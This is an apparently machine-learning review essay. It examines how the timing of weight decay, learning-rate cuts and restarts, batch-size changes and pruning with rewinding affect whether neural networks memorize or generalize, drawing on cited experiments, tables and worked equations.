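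In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) varied when they applied temporary weight decay to language models. In one set of runs, they applied it to a model with 162 million weights for a tenth of training. The decay lowered the final loss by 0.018 when it began at the start of training and by 0.024 when it began 20 percent of the way through, but raised the loss by 0.006 when it began at 60 percent. It multiplied the weights by the same factor each time, so the reversal can't be due to weaker decay late in training. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, early decay also lowered the loss and late decay raised it.

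A late window also leaves the model less time to recover. The researchers therefore compared runs of a model with 405 million weights at the same number of steps after each window. Early decay still helped and late decay still hurt. The comparison is imperfect because the late run reached the final part of the schedule, where the learning rate falls.

This is good evidence for the second claim, that the response depends on the network's state, though most configurations had only one run. It counts against the third claim, because a critical period for decay can evidently occur without a memorized solution. The 1.4-billion-weight model had little opportunity to memorize individual examples by repetition, since it trained on about 29 billion tokens (pieces of text) from a dataset of 100 billion.

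In the same work, the apparent effect of weight decay depended on when the loss was measured. One schedule applied decay to the 1.4-billion-weight model for the first 44 percent of training. When the decay ended, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a control trained without decay. Its loss fell below the control's only after 73 percent of training and finished 0.028 lower. An experimenter who stopped when the decay ended would have concluded that it was harmful, and one who stopped when the two losses were equal would have found no effect.

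Small transformers can show a different order. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, gave networks a number and two symbols, each of which stood for a fixed reshuffling of sixteen numbers. The network had to apply both reshufflings in turn. Training covered 45 of the 64 pairs of symbols, and the test used the other 19. Each window had the same total decay, and each result is an average of three runs of 20,000 steps:

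| Steps with decay | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0–5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000–20,000 | 74% |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Decay in the last quarter of training raised accuracy in networks that would otherwise have stayed near chance, much as it does in grokking. Ali says the first window failed because decay does nothing before the network has begun to memorize. But decay from step 400 to step 5,400 brought accuracy to 93 percent, and that window shares 4,600 steps with the one that failed. Strong decay in the first few hundred steps may instead do harm that later steps don't undo. This would fit Ali's finding that decay at a similar strength throughout training also left accuracy low.

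The amount of weight decay applied is uncertain. Under Ali's published update rule, decay alone would shrink a weight by only about 6 percent over a whole window, which seems too little for effects this large. The code may apply decay without multiplying it by the learning rate.

*One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies found critical periods early in training but had no systematic way to locate them, and proposes tracking an estimate of generalization during the run. A fixed rule such as "the first quarter of training" would not suit all the experiments above. Decay worked best at the start for ResNet-18, somewhat after the start for the 162-million-weight language model, and in the middle for Ali's transformers.

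### What a null response can mean

If adding weight decay to a network doesn't change its test accuracy, there are at least three possible reasons, and two of them are compatible with a memorized solution.

**The network may have little room to improve.** Golatkar and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached about 93 percent test accuracy without any decay, so even perfectly timed decay could add only about two points. A grokking network on its plateau has chance-level test accuracy and can improve much more. This probably explains much of the contrast in late decay's effect between the two settings.

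**The change may be too weak, or the run too short.** An experimenter can check this by applying the same weight decay for the same length of time to a network known to have memorized its training data. Another check is to raise the decay coefficient as the learning rate falls, so that their product, $\eta\lambda$, stays constant. Golatkar and colleagues didn't run this version, which in their schedule would require a coefficient of about 0.0023 at epoch 50 instead of 0.0005, and more later on. It would restore the strength of the shrinkage but not the size of the gradient steps, so the low learning rate would remain a possible cause of a second null result.

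**A general solution may be out of reach.** Ali tested decay windows on SCAN, where networks translate commands into actions. The training set contained "jump" only on its own, and the test set used it in combinations such as "jump twice". No network translated any test command fully correctly, with or without decay and regardless of its timing. The networks had fitted their training commands but failed on new ones, yet their lack of response to decay looks the same as that of a network with nothing left to learn. Grokking networks can fail to respond for a similar reason when their training set has too few distinct facts.

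One way to check for the third reason is to look for a run with the same architecture and data that does generalize. Many ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 do. Liu and colleagues' networks even recovered after memorizing random labels, a much worse starting point than epoch 50 of an ordinary run, but their learning rate was first raised back to 0.1. Golatkar and colleagues' late-decay networks could therefore probably still have reached the better solution, and the low learning rate may have kept them from doing so.

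## What does a network learn when the learning rate is lowered or the batch enlarged?

Experimenters usually start training an image classifier at a high learning rate and cut it later, and test accuracy often jumps just after a cut. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01, and divided both rates by five at epochs 60, 120 and 150. Until epoch 60, the low-rate network did better on both training images and new ones. After the first cut, the high-rate network overtook it on new images and finished at 90.4 percent accuracy, against 84.9 percent for the low-rate network.

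If a cut lets a network learn something that the old rate had blocked, the jump might reveal what the network relied on before.

### Two patterns in one dataset

Li and colleagues explain the result by the order in which a network learns different patterns. They prove this for a two-layer network on artificial data with two labels. Each input contains one or both of these patterns:

- **A linear pattern.** A straight boundary separates the two labels, so the pattern is easy to fit. However, the inputs are noisy and have many dimensions, so it takes many examples to locate the boundary accurately.
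- **A three-point pattern.** The inputs lie along three nearly identical directions. The middle direction has one label and the two outer directions have the other. No straight boundary separates them, which makes the pattern harder to fit, but a few examples are enough to get new cases right.

Suppose that 20 percent of the training examples contain only the linear pattern, 20 percent only the three-point pattern, and 60 percent both.

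A network that starts at a high learning rate first learns the linear pattern from the 80 percent of examples that contain it. After the rate is lowered, the network learns the three-point pattern from the examples that contain only that pattern.

A network trained at a low learning rate throughout learns the three-point pattern almost immediately. That pattern is enough to classify the 60 percent of examples that contain both patterns, so their gradients shrink to almost nothing and the network learns little about the linear pattern from them. It has to learn the linear pattern from the 20 percent of examples that contain only that pattern. Both networks fit the training data, but the low-rate network makes more mistakes on new inputs that contain only the linear pattern.

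In the theorem itself, the share $p$ of linear-only examples is much smaller, and there are only half as many of them as the pattern has dimensions, $d$. With a low learning rate throughout, test error is at least a constant times $p$. With a high rate followed by a cut, it is at most about $p\sqrt{d/N}$, ignoring logarithms, where $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 examples per dimension, $\sqrt{d/N}$ is 0.1.

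### Why a high rate blocks the three-point pattern

Each neuron in this network outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. To learn the three-point pattern, the network needs some neurons that are active for an outer direction but output zero for the middle one. Because the directions are close together, the switching point of such a neuron has to fall in a very narrow gap.

In the theorem, random noise added to the gradient at every training step stands in for the noise from sampling batches. At a high learning rate, this noise keeps moving the neurons' switching points. Some are always in the gap, but none stays there long enough for its neuron to learn the pattern. At a low rate, the same switching points stay in the gap, and their neurons learn the pattern quickly. The linear pattern doesn't require switching points in the gap, because neurons can contribute to a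 straight boundary wherever they switch on.

The proof makes this exact. Let $z$ be the middle direction, $z+\zeta$ and $z-\zeta$ the outer ones, and $g$ the part of the output that depends on this pattern. Correct answers require $g$ to be positive at $z$ and negative on both sides, which makes the following quantity negative:

$$g(z+\zeta) + g(z-\zeta) - 2g(z)$$

The quantity is zero if $g$ is linear across the three points. Li and colleagues prove that at the high learning rate it stays close to zero for the first $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the timescale on which weight decay shrinks the weights. After the learning rate is cut, the switching points barely move, and the network can then learn the three-point pattern without losing the linear one.

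### The patch experiment

To test the idea on a real classifier, Li and colleagues added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to some CIFAR-10 images. The patch varied slightly with the image's class, so it was enough to predict the label. About 20 percent of training updates used clean images, 16 percent used the patch alone, and 64 percent used images with the patch added. They trained one WideResNet at a learning rate of 0.1, cut to 0.004 at epoch 30, and another at 0.004 for all 60 epochs.

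The low-rate network learned the patch almost at once, while the high-rate network learned it only after its learning rate was cut. The table gives accuracy on new images at the end of training. The last two rows are for comparison networks trained without the patch.

| Training images | New images | High rate, then cut | Low rate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patches | Clean | 87.6% | 69.9% |
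| With patches | Mixed, as in training | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| All 50,000, clean | Clean | 90% | 83% |
| Only 10,000, clean | Clean | 76% | 65% |

Adding 40,000 photographs without patches raises the low-rate network's accuracy by 18 points, from 65 to 83 percent. When those photographs have patches, its accuracy rises by only 5 points. The high-rate network gains 14 points without patches and 12 with them. This fits the theory that the low-rate network learned little from photographs it could already classify by the patch.

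A third network trained at the low rate, with random noise added inside it until epoch 30. It also learned the patch only after the noise stopped, and reached 81.4 percent accuracy on clean images. Since its learning rate never changed, noise probably explains much of the difference between the other two networks.

Li and colleagues adjusted the strength of the patch so that networks trained at the two learning rates would rely on it to different degrees. Otherwise, both networks might have ignored it or both might have relied on it too much. The experiment shows that cutting the learning rate can change which pattern a network learns, but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

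### Is the patch a memorized solution?

Li and colleagues call the patch "memorizable", but a network that has learned it, as the high-rate network did at epoch 30, can also label new images that contain it. Its solution is general when judged on new patched images, but on clean images the network looks as if it had memorized its training set. The experiment separates patterns by how a network fits them, which is different from separating memorized solutions from general ones.

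*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives clearer evidence on memorization, using a purpose-built dataset with ten classes. Half of the data contained simple patterns, with ten variants per class, and the other half contained complex ones, with a hundred. A WideResNet learned the simple patterns quickly at a high learning rate, and most of the gain after the rate cut came from the complex ones. A constant low rate gave about the same final accuracy.

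The result changed when 10 percent of the data was noise. The network trained at a constant low rate fitted more of the noisy examples and did worse on the complex patterns than the network that started at a high rate. The researchers measured memorization directly by tracking accuracy on the noisy examples separately.

This is good evidence that a high early rate discourages memorization, at least on artificial data. But it comes from comparing whole runs, so it doesn't show what cutting the rate mid-training would reveal about a network that had already memorized its data. Results on the two datasets also show that a low rate can help a network learn things as different as a patch, complex patterns and noise.

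Researchers disagree about which patterns a high learning rate favors. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on data with sixteen features, each sufficient to predict the label. Networks trained at low rates learned a little about every feature but none reliably, while those trained at a moderately high rate learned a few features well, and this preference remained after the rate was lowered.

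On CIFAR-10, a moderately high learning rate made a ResNet-18 rely more on medium-scale detail than on background color or very coarse shapes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that high learning rates may favor complex features when these are more useful, and do not necessarily favor the features that are easiest to fit. They discuss memorization but do not measure it.

### What a jump after a cut can show

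A cut can raise accuracy even when the network learns nothing new. Near a minimum, gradient noise keeps the weights moving around. Along one direction with curvature $h$, if the noise in each step's gradient has variance $s^2$, the position settles into a spread with variance

$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h)}$$

The average extra loss is $\tfrac12 hV$, or about $\eta s^2/4$ when the learning rate $\eta$ is well below the curvature limit. With $s^2 = 4$, a rate of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a rate of 0.01 adds about 0.01. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore removes nine tenths of the extra loss, whether the solution at the minimum is memorized or general.

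Kaichao You and colleagues reject the explanation that cutting the learning rate only helps the network settle into a minimum. They argue that if this were true, the network's best accuracy before the cut should match its best accuracy afterward, and it doesn't. This would be a good argument if the weights could move in only a few directions, because they would sometimes pass close to the minimum. But the weights can move in millions of directions and are always far from the minimum along some of them, so noise hurts even the best checkpoint before the cut.

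Averaging the weights of several checkpoints is a better way to separate the two explanations, because it cancels much of the noise without a cut. Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs at many different fixed rates. They then either cut the rate or kept it and averaged the weights of five checkpoints. The results depended on the rate used before the change:

- **Low enough to fit the training data.** Neither lowering the rate further nor averaging made a noticeable difference to test accuracy.
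- **Slightly too high to fit the data.** Both methods gave the best networks in the study. Cuts to different rates led to equally good solutions with almost no loss barrier between them.
- **Much too high.** Both methods gave worse results. Cuts to different rates also led to solutions of different quality, with barriers in training error between them.

When the learning rate was slightly too high to fit the data, averaging checkpoints gave much of the benefit of cutting the rate. This suggests that the network had already found a good region and the cut mostly removed noise. In the patch experiment, by contrast, the network seems to have learned a new pattern after the cut. An experimenter who sees a jump after a cut could average checkpoints from before it. If the average reproduces the whole jump, the network probably learned little new after the cut.

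The result for low rates is a more serious problem for a test of memorization. Those networks all fitted their training data, and the ones trained at lower rates did worse on test images, but cutting the rate changed none of them much. We therefore learn little by lowering the learning rate of a network that has already fitted its data, although that is when the difference between memorized and general solutions matters most.

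Cutting the learning rate also does little when there is no batch noise to remove. You et al. trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 using the entire training set in every step. Final training loss and test accuracy were almost the same no matter when they cut the rate. Many grokking experiments also use the full training set in every step, so a cut during the plateau would mainly slow training and weaken weight decay.

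Even a large jump in accuracy on test images is little evidence of what kind of features a network has gained. You et al. trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and cut the learning rate twice. Accuracy was 54.0 percent before the first cut, 69.3 percent before the second and 75.9 percent at the end. They then used the network's features, without further training, to classify a different set of photographs, Caltech256. Between the two cuts, accuracy rose 15.3 points on ImageNet and 5.7 on Caltech256, so the Caltech256 gain was 0.37 times the ImageNet gain. After the second cut, it was 0.33 times the ImageNet gain.

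You et al. found that the ratio also fell on the three other datasets they tried. They take this to mean that later stages add more complex features, which transfer less well. Most of the declines are small, however, and the network may have had less room to improve on the new datasets by then. The features still worked on new ImageNet photographs, so the poorer transfer isn't a sign that the network memorized its training images.

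A jump in training accuracy after a cut in the learning rate shows that the old rate was preventing the network from fitting some of its data, but not whether the network then fitted them with a rule or by memorizing. A jump in test accuracy shows, by definition, that the network improved on new examples.

### Enlarging the batch instead of cutting the rate

A larger batch also reduces gradient noise. In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) tested whether enlarging the batch could replace cutting the learning rate. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a starting rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. In one schedule they cut the rate fivefold at several points, and in another they enlarged the batch fivefold at the same points. In a third, they enlarged the batch once and then cut the rate.

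The three training-loss curves were almost identical when plotted by epoch, and so were the test-accuracy curves. In another comparison, cutting the learning rate gave 94.3 percent test accuracy after about 80,000 steps, and enlarging the batch gave 94.4 percent after about 29,000. The schedules also gave closely matching results with Adam.

The learning rates summed over one epoch are about the same in both schedules, which helps explain the match. After a fivefold cut in the rate, an epoch has 391 steps at 0.02, which sum to about 7.8. After a fivefold increase in batch size, it has 78 steps at 0.1, which also sum to 7.8. Besides having equal noise, the two schedules therefore allow about the same total movement along the gradient and apply the same total weight decay.

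So enlarging the batch doesn't provide an independent test. If a network responds in the same way to a lower learning rate and to a larger batch, both responses probably have the same cause. The effects can differ near the curvature limit, because a larger batch leaves the learning rate unchanged. Smith and colleagues measured loss and accuracy but not memorization.

### Switching to large batches at different times

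Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, did vary when the change was made. They first compared whole runs on six combinations of network and dataset, with batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Both kinds of run fitted the training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches. The large-batch solutions were also much sharper, meaning small changes to the weights raised the loss more.

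Next, they trained networks with small batches for 100 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. From every checkpoint, they trained a branch with large batches for another 100 epochs. Branches from the first few checkpoints were no better than networks trained only with large batches, and just as sharp. Branches from later checkpoints were flatter and had higher test accuracy.

Keskar and colleagues suggest that noise from small batches first moves the network out of sharp regions, and that large batches can then safely complete training. All the branches trained for the same number of epochs after the switch, so the amount of training left can't explain the difference. This supports the second claim, that the response depends on the network's state.

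A simpler explanation is that early branches may have done poorly because they had too few steps to improve a poor starting point, while late ones started from networks that were already good. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 196 steps with small batches but only 10 with large ones, so a large-batch branch takes about 1,000 steps in 100 epochs, about as many as a small-batch run takes in five.

Researchers have disagreed about whether extra steps would help. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) notes that the gap in Keskar and colleagues' whole runs seemed to remain even when they trained until the loss stopped improving. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes a reply to Keskar and colleagues in which researchers attributed the gap to the smaller number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number.

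Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness, which is a poor substitute for measuring memorization. When they trained one of their CIFAR-10 networks on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the large-batch version reached 90.3 percent test accuracy and the small-batch version reached 89.8 percent. Yet the large-batch version was more than fifty times as sharp as the small-batch network from the original comparison.

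### The largest harmless batch in a language model

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested how large the batch can be at different stages of a language model's training without noticeably raising the loss. They used OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose checkpoints and training data are public. From each checkpoint, they trained several branches, multiplying the batch size by a different $k$ in each and the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, a common rule for Adam. After 2 billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose branch had a loss at most 0.01 above that of every branch with a smaller batch.

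This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The pattern was similar in both models.

Every branch trained on the same number of tokens, so this further supports the second claim. It also matches Keskar and colleagues' finding that large batches do more harm early in training than later. However, the 0.01 tolerance is arbitrary, and the method assumes that a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind again.

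The rise in critical batch size doesn't depend on any known change from memorizing to generalizing. A more ordinary explanation is that the gradient is large compared with its noise early in training, so averaging over more examples adds little. But when Merrill and colleagues measured this ratio, it gave critical batch sizes several orders of magnitude too small, and in the larger model it didn't follow the critical batch size's trend over time, so the explanation is incomplete.

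They used their measurements to train a model with 1 billion weights, doubling the batch size twice during 608 billion tokens. The model then had a cooldown of 50 billion tokens, a final phase in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. The two comparison runs also had a cooldown.

| Batch size | Loss before cooldown | Loss after cooldown | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 2.606 | 2.549 | 0.057 |
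| 1,024, rising to 4,096 | 2.589 | 2.543 | 0.046 |
| 4,096 throughout | 2.596 | 2.551 | 0.046 |

The run with small batches throughout had the highest loss before the cooldown and improved the most during it. Its final loss was 0.002 lower than that of the run with large batches throughout, but with only one run of each, the difference could be chance.

Merrill and colleagues compared losses, including on text from outside the training mix, but did not test whether the models had memorized particular passages. The branches and the cooldown therefore cannot show how either change affects memorization.

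### Batch size and memorized facts

There is little evidence on how a mid-training change in batch size affects memorization. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, but they reduced the batch instead of enlarging it. They continued training OLMo checkpoints on the usual text but inserted passages about invented people, places and events. Some passages appeared ten times in the same words, others ten times in different paraphrases, and the rest only once.

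The experiment tested three levels of learning: recalling a sentence from a passage exactly, completing a paraphrase of it, and combining facts from several sentences. Each time the network trained on a passage, the correct words became more likely, but this gain faded as it trained on other text.

They compared the usual batch of 2,048 sequences with a batch of 128. The table gives the share of the gain that the 7-billion-weight model lost with each tenfold increase in training steps, starting from a checkpoint at 500 billion tokens.

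| Test | Same words, batch 2,048 | Same words, batch 128 | Paraphrases, batch 2,048 | Paraphrases, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

With small batches, the model forgot faster on all three tests. The forgetting rate rose proportionally most for combined facts, which require the most generalization, but it also rose for exact recall. The effect of batch size therefore doesn't clearly separate memorization from generalization.

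The small-batch and large-batch runs also differed in more than batch size. The small-batch runs started with a fresh optimizer state, which made their first steps unstable, while the large-batch runs kept the saved one. Each invented passage also made up a share of a small batch sixteen times larger than its share of a large one, which may be why the small-batch models learned more each time they saw a passage. The learning rate was the same in both, so gradient noise was much higher in the small-batch runs.

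Chang and colleagues estimate that small batches make a model completely forget a fact dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. For sentences repeated word for word, their estimates fall from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. But each small-batch step uses one sixteenth as many tokens, so the model forgets only about 2.3 times sooner when measured in steps.

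## Do learning-rate restarts and rewinding move a network to a different solution?

Lowering the learning rate lets a network settle near its current weights, and raising it again might push the network away from there. If memorized solutions were easier to leave than general ones, raising the rate could test for memorization. But researchers usually raise a decayed rate to speed up training (warm restarts) or to repair a network after deleting some of its weights (learning-rate rewinding). Some explain the benefit as a move from one minimum of the loss to another.

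### The warm-restart schedule

Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, divide training into cycles. Within a cycle, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,T_{\text{cur}}}{T_i}\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of cycle $i$ and $T_{\text{cur}}$ is the time since it began. With a maximum of 0.05, a minimum of zero and a cycle of 40 epochs, the learning rate is 0.043 after 10 epochs, 0.025 after 20 and 0.007 after 30. At epoch 40 it reaches zero and jumps back to 0.05, while the weights stay as they are. The cycles can all have the same length, or each can be twice as long as the one before.

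Loshchilov and Hutter trained a wide ResNet for 200 epochs with several schedules. The table gives median test error over five runs.

| Schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise cuts from 0.05 | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| One cosine cycle, no restart | 3.86% | 19.98% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| Doubling cycles, starting with 10 epochs | 4.03% | 19.58% |

The run without a restart had the lowest error on CIFAR-10, and the run with doubling cycles had the lowest on CIFAR-100. The differences are small, so restarts don't reliably lead to a better final network. Their main advantage was that schedules with doubling cycles reached good error rates two to four times sooner than stepwise learning-rate cuts. Loshchilov and Hutter mention that restarts can help when a loss has many minima, but they don't claim to have observed this.

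### Snapshots that make different mistakes

In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) claim that each learning-rate cycle ends in a minimum, and that the next restart lets the network escape it and reach another. They saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, just before the restart, and averaged the copies' predictions.

They trained a 100-layer DenseNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs in six cycles. The averaged snapshots had a test error of 17.4 percent, against 19.3 percent for a single network. Six snapshots from a run with stepwise learning-rate cuts did no better than the single network. Starting each cycle from new random weights gave a higher error than continuing from the previous cycle, 18.4 percent, so the larger network benefited from what it had learned in earlier cycles.

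Averaging predictions only helps if the snapshots make different mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that predictions from different cycles were less correlated than those from the last few snapshots of the stepwise run. In a smaller DenseNet, test error also rose along the straight line between the final network and most earlier snapshots. Loshchilov and Hutter reproduced the benefit with snapshots from epochs 30, 70 and 150, but found no benefit with snapshots from epochs 148, 149 and 150.

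This is good evidence that restarts change the function a network computes, but little evidence that they change the kind of solution, because independently trained networks also make different mistakes even when they all generalize well. The snapshots in the interpolation test had roughly equal test error, so there is no sign that some had memorized their data and others had not.

### Did the restarted network cross a barrier?

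In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues tested the claim about minima more directly. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, resetting the learning rate to 0.05 at the start of each cycle and making each cycle twice as long as the last. They saved the weights just before the restarts at epochs 30, 70 and 150. For comparison, they trained the same network with stepwise cuts to the learning rate at epochs 60 and 150, and saved weights before and after the cuts.

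In the restarted run, training loss was much higher on the straight line between the weights at epochs 70 and 150 than at either end, and the same was true for epochs 30 and 150. In the stepwise run, loss fell almost linearly along the line from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, with no such barrier.

The restarted run also took larger steps in total, which could explain the difference. A cosine cycle has an average rate of half its maximum, here 0.025, so the learning rates between two checkpoints are easy to add up:

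| Checkpoints | Schedule | Sum of learning rates between them | Training-loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 70 | Restarts | 1.0 | None reported |
| 70 and 150 | Restarts | 2.0 | Yes |
| 30 and 150 | Restarts | 3.0 | Yes |
| 55 and 165 | Stepwise cuts | 1.2 | No |

Gotmare and colleagues report barriers only for the two pairs with the largest summed learning rates. The barriers may therefore come from the total movement rather than from the sudden jump in the rate. Isolating the jump would require a run without restarts whose learning rates add up to the same total.

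Despite the barriers, Gotmare and colleagues doubt that the network escaped from one minimum to another. They plotted the loss on a plane through the checkpoints at epochs 70 and 150 and found that neither checkpoint was a local minimum and that the two didn't appear to lie in separate basins. They say Huang and colleagues' account may be oversimplified.

They also compared the network's activations just before the restart at epoch 150 with those at epoch 155, using a measure that ignores the order and scale of the neurons. They concluded that the restart hadn't greatly changed the network, especially in its earlier layers. However, five epochs is a short time, and the learning rate was still near its maximum at epoch 155.

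### Why a barrier doesn't reveal the kind of solution

Reordering neurons can put a barrier between two networks that compute the same function, and a small example shows how high it can be. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x) = a_1\max(w_1x,\,0) + a_2\max(w_2x,\,0)$$

In network A, the first neuron has $w_1 = a_1 = 1$ and the second has $w_2 = a_2 = -1$. The first handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the output is always $x$. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so its output is also always $x$. A blend with a share $s$ of network A and $1-s$ of network B gives

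$$f_s(x) = (2s-1)^2\,x$$

Halfway between A and B, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero too. If the correct answer is $x$, the squared error at $x = 1$ is 0 for A and B and 1 at the midpoint. This barrier is as high as the error of a network that has learned nothing, even though A and B follow the same rule.

A restart is unlikely to swap neurons this neatly, but the example shows that a barrier describes the weights along one line between two networks, which may compute the same function or different ones.

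The VGG-16 results show that a training-loss barrier is a poor guide to generalization. Blending the checkpoints from epochs 70 and 150 gave networks with higher training loss than either checkpoint but lower validation loss, measured on images kept out of training. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, saw test error rise when they blended their snapshots. They used a different network and restarted at a learning rate four times as high, either of which might explain the disagreement.

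A curved path between the same two checkpoints had the opposite properties. Gotmare and colleagues found it by training a bend point to keep the loss low along the path. Training loss at the bend was lower than at epoch 150, but networks along the path did worse on new images. Treating the lack of a barrier as a sign of a general solution would therefore have favored networks that generalized worse.

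They also found curves of this kind between an ordinary VGG-16 and six others, each trained with one change, such as a much larger batch, weaker weight decay or no data augmentation. Every point on these curves generalized almost as well as the networks at the ends, so whether two networks look separate depends partly on the path taken between them.

### Three ways to retrain a pruned network

Pruning deletes part of a trained network, often the weights closest to zero, to make it smaller. This usually lowers accuracy, so engineers train the remaining weights further. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three ways of doing this for $t$ epochs after an original run of $T$ epochs:

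- **Fine-tuning** keeps the final weights and trains them at the last, lowest learning rate.
- **Weight rewinding** sets the remaining weights back to their values at epoch $T-t$ and repeats the rest of the learning-rate schedule.
- **Learning-rate rewinding** keeps the final weights but repeats the schedule from epoch $T-t$.

How far the learning rate rises depends on $t$, the number of retraining epochs. Their ResNet-56 trained for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136 and 0.001 after that. Retraining for 30 epochs repeats only part of the 0.001 phase, so learning-rate rewinding is identical to fine-tuning. Retraining for 80 epochs raises the rate to 0.01, and retraining for more than 91 epochs raises it to 0.1.

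Learning-rate rewinding did as well as weight rewinding or slightly better, and both generally beat fine-tuning. Renda and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest 20 percent of a ResNet-50's remaining weights and retrained it with learning-rate rewinding. The network still matched its original ImageNet accuracy of about 76 percent with 17 percent of its weights left, a compression of 5.96 times. Reaching that compression takes eight rounds of retraining for 90 epochs each, on top of the original 90.

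They also tried a fourth method, which rewinds the weights but uses the low final rate. This completes a comparison of two starting points with two schedules:

| Starting weights | Low final rate | Earlier, higher part of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Final | Fine-tuning: lower accuracy | Learning-rate rewinding: highest |
| Earlier | Fourth method: slightly below fine-tuning | Weight rewinding: close to the highest |

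The learning-rate schedule affected accuracy more than the starting weights did. With either set of weights, accuracy was high if the learning rate went back up and lower if it didn't.

Rewinding the learning-rate schedule increases total weight decay as well as step size. For ResNet-56, the learning rates in a full repeat of the schedule add up to 9.6 over 182 epochs, compared with 0.18 for fine-tuning, so the total weight decay is about 53 times as large. With the published settings, a weight that got no gradient from the loss would shrink to less than 0.1 percent of its size under the full schedule, but only to 87 percent under fine-tuning. Renda and colleagues didn't vary weight decay separately, and they leave open why the rewound schedule works better.

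*Reproducibility Study* (2021) reproduced the original results of this comparison. But on wide ResNets, learning-rate rewinding lowered accuracy when pruning had removed only a small share of the weights, so the higher schedule doesn't always help.

### Is the high learning rate enough?

Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, tested whether the gain depends on repeating the original schedule. They compared fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding with two schedules that warm up to the highest learning rate of the original training and then decay, one in steps and the other along a cosine. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs, for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 35 percent of its weights removed. The unpruned network scored 93.15 percent.

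| Retraining schedule | 40 epochs | 56 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning at the lowest rate | 92.25% | 92.48% |
| High rate, then steps down | 92.83% | 92.89% |
| High rate, then cosine | 92.81% | 93.26% |

On CIFAR-10, learning-rate rewinding and the two other schedules with high learning rates consistently beat fine-tuning, so the high rate matters more than the exact schedule. Le and Hua conclude that the high rate explains why learning-rate rewinding works.

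They offer two reasons why a high learning rate might help after pruning. It may move the pruned network from a poor local minimum to a better one, or it may simply speed up convergence. Their experiments can't distinguish between these because they measured accuracy, but not how far the weights moved or whether a barrier separated the networks before and after retraining.

More epochs of fine-tuning didn't always close the gap. In one test, a ResNet-56 pruned during training scored 67.7 percent on CIFAR-100. Another 200 epochs of fine-tuning left it at 67.6 percent, while 100 epochs with the cosine schedule raised it to 69.1 percent. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning only needs somewhat more time, though its steps may have been too small to get far in 200 epochs.

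A short retraining period can reverse the result. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 did worse with the cosine schedule than with fine-tuning when retrained for fewer than about 45 epochs. A high learning rate first disturbs the network, which then needs time to settle.

Later work also attributes the gain to using the available training time well. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Retraining* relates the findings of both groups to research on training under a fixed budget and reports that a simple linear schedule can greatly shorten retraining. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) still lists the benefit of a larger learning rate during retraining as a mystery that earlier work had not explained.

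### Weights that change sign

Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, looked inside the networks to see which weights had changed from positive to negative or the reverse. They compared learning-rate rewinding with weight rewinding, and began with a single neuron that computes

$$f(x) = a\max(wx,\,0)$$

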